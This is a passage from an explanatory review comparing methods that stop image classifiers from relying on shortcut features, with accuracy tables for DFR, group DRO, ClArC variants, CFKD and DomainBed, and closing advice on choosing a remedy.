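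They trained a small network, ResNet-18, from random weights on each dataset and then tried to repair it with five methods. Two of these were DFR and group DRO, and a third was counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). The other two start by finding the direction v in the network's internal features that goes with Z among images of one class:

- P-ClArC projects every image's features so that they no longer vary along v, then briefly retrains the later layers.
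- RR-ClArC keeps the features but fine-tunes the network with the penalty (∇f·v)², which is large when moving along v changes the prediction.

The table shows average group accuracy. In the "one-sided" dataset, only one class had a rare group.

| Dataset (shortcut) | Before | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
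| Smiling faces (watermark) | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair (gender) | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Tumour tissue (hospital's colour cast) | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Tumour tissue, one-sided | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Follicles (size) | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |
| Average of all nine datasets | 64.7% | 68.8% | 71.3% | 75.2% | 78.9% | 84.1% |

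CFKD performed best on six of the nine datasets, and it needs no labels for Z. It creates new examples of the rare combinations, while DFR uses only the few that exist. CFKD did not help on one-sided tumour tissue, and the researchers couldn't tell why because they lacked the expertise to judge whether the generated tissue was realistic.

The comparison favours CFKD in some ways. Its teacher was a classifier trained on balanced data, which stood in for a human expert. Bender also helped to develop CFKD. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend using new images for DFR, but here it had to reuse the network's training images. The network usually classified these perfectly already, so there was almost no error left to learn from. Group DRO started from the biased network instead of training a new one.

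The follicle data suggest that a few more training examples would narrow the gap between DFR and CFKD. The smallest group there had 93 training images, and DFR came within 1.2 points of CFKD. That difference means little with a test set of about 150 images.

Choosing the training settings was as hard as the training itself. If two rare groups have two validation images each, a network that guesses on them gets all four right one time in 16. Among 20 such networks, the chance that at least one gets all four right is about 72%. This problem is worst for methods with many settings. On the follicles, choosing the version of P-ClArC by validation score gave 76.6% test accuracy, when a different way of computing v would have given 81.1%.

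Most of these methods also need someone to label Z. Delzer and Bender tried to automate the labelling by clustering heatmaps of which parts of each image influenced the network's output. This worked well only for the brightness of the squares. For the watermark, 20% of the images assigned to one rare group belonged there. For gender, they found no usable clusters because the images often grouped by background colour instead.

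### Can ordinary training do just as well?

Some researchers have questioned whether invariance methods help at all. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a benchmark for classifiers trained on data from several sources and tested on a new one. The paper compared nine algorithms on seven image datasets. The algorithms included gradient reversal, MMD penalties, group DRO and invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for a representation where the same linear classifier is best for every source.

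The DomainBed study tried 20 random settings for each algorithm and test source, and repeated the whole process three times, training 45,900 networks in total. Carefully tuned ordinary training matched the state of the art. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it reached 85.7% accuracy, while the best earlier result was 84.5%. Some of this gain came from a larger network and from random crops and colour changes during training, but the specialised methods had the same advantages in DomainBed and still did no better overall. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) lists published PACS scores of 85.5% for ordinary training, 84.4% for group DRO, 83.7% for gradient reversal, 82.6% for its class-conditional version and 83.5% for IRM.

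Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. Choosing them with validation data from the training sources favors whatever works there, including shortcuts, while using data from the new source makes the test unfair.

DomainBed provides limited evidence about known shortcuts. In all but one of its datasets, the source changes how the images look but probably not how they relate to their labels, so there is often no strong association between Y and Z to remove. When there is one, removing it can produce large gains, as rebalancing did on the inverted X-rays.

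In a newer study, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on combinations of video, sound, text and other signals, and found more mixed results. The table shows average accuracy on new sources. The adversarial method uses gradient reversal to hide the source. "Trained on the new source" is an upper reference point.

| Task | Ordinary training | Adversarial method | Best method | Trained on the new source |
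|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions (video, sound and motion) | 63.0% | 65.9% | 68.1% | 74.5% |
| Motor faults | 69.9% | 70.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment | 65.6% | 66.1% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues call the improvements marginal, which is accurate for the sentiment task but not for motor faults. No method was best on every task, and one that did well on kitchen actions came last on motor faults, below ordinary training. The adversarial method helped a little on each of these tasks but never came close to closing the gap.

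### Large pretrained models

Large pretrained encoders have made the PACS benchmark much easier. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), an ordinary linear classifier on features from a smaller version of CLIP averaged 95.0% accuracy, about ten points higher than the fine-tuned networks in DomainBed. Giving the classifier information about the image's style usually helped, but only marginally with the largest models.

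High scores like these may partly reflect pretraining on similar images, a form of data leakage that *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) warns often compromises such tests. The paper also argues that forcing a pretrained model to ignore all differences between sources could make it lose useful features. Its method therefore trains the encoder to recognise the source, while keeping the classification head independent of the source.

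Ordinary fine-tuning of a pretrained model does not guarantee robustness. In *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026), a new method that uses a biomedical image model's frozen features clearly outperformed full and partial fine-tuning on every dataset. When a good pretrained encoder is available, it therefore makes sense to try simple classifiers on top of it first, although they can still rely on shortcuts in the new training data.

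### Demographic shortcuts at new hospitals

Hiding Z may matter more when a classifier is used in a new place. Yang, Zhang and colleagues studied classifiers for chest X-rays, skin images and eye scans in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI in Real-World Generalization* (Nature Medicine, 2024). Their X-rays came from six collections around the world, which let them test the classifiers on data from other sources. They found that the classifiers used demographic attributes as shortcuts when predicting disease.

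Correcting these shortcuts reduced the gaps between demographic groups on data from the original source, but the classifiers that were fairest there were not reliably the fairest elsewhere. Classifiers that encoded less demographic information were often fairer in new settings, which is a reason to run the attacker test even when Z need not be secret. However, this is only a pattern across trained models, so erasing the information from a given classifier might not make it fairer.

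### Choosing a remedy

The choice depends mostly on what data and access are available:

- If Z is labelled and every combination of Y and Z has at least dozens of examples, start with rebalancing. With control over training, compare it with group DRO, using strong regularisation. If the network already exists, retrain its last layer on balanced examples it has not seen.
- If some combinations have only a handful of examples, those examples are needed for testing, so choose a method with few settings. Realistic edits of Z are the best way to get more training examples, and collecting real ones is better still.
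- If a combination is missing entirely, reweighting cannot help, so edited examples or new data have to supply it.
- If Z has no labels but someone can edit inputs and judge the results, counterfactual knowledge distillation can find and repair shortcuts at once. Without an editor, one option is to retrain the last layer on held-out examples and give more weight to those the network gets wrong. Kirichenko and colleagues report that Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this successfully without a balanced set.
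- If only a frozen representation is available, train a new linear classifier on balanced data. Erase Z only if the representation has to hide it, and use within-label erasure if Y and Z are strongly associated.
- If Z must be unrecoverable and training is possible, rebalance first and then add an adversary or split the representation. New attackers should test the result within each label.

For individual decisions, such as a diagnosis or a job application, the editing test matters most, as classifier D shows.
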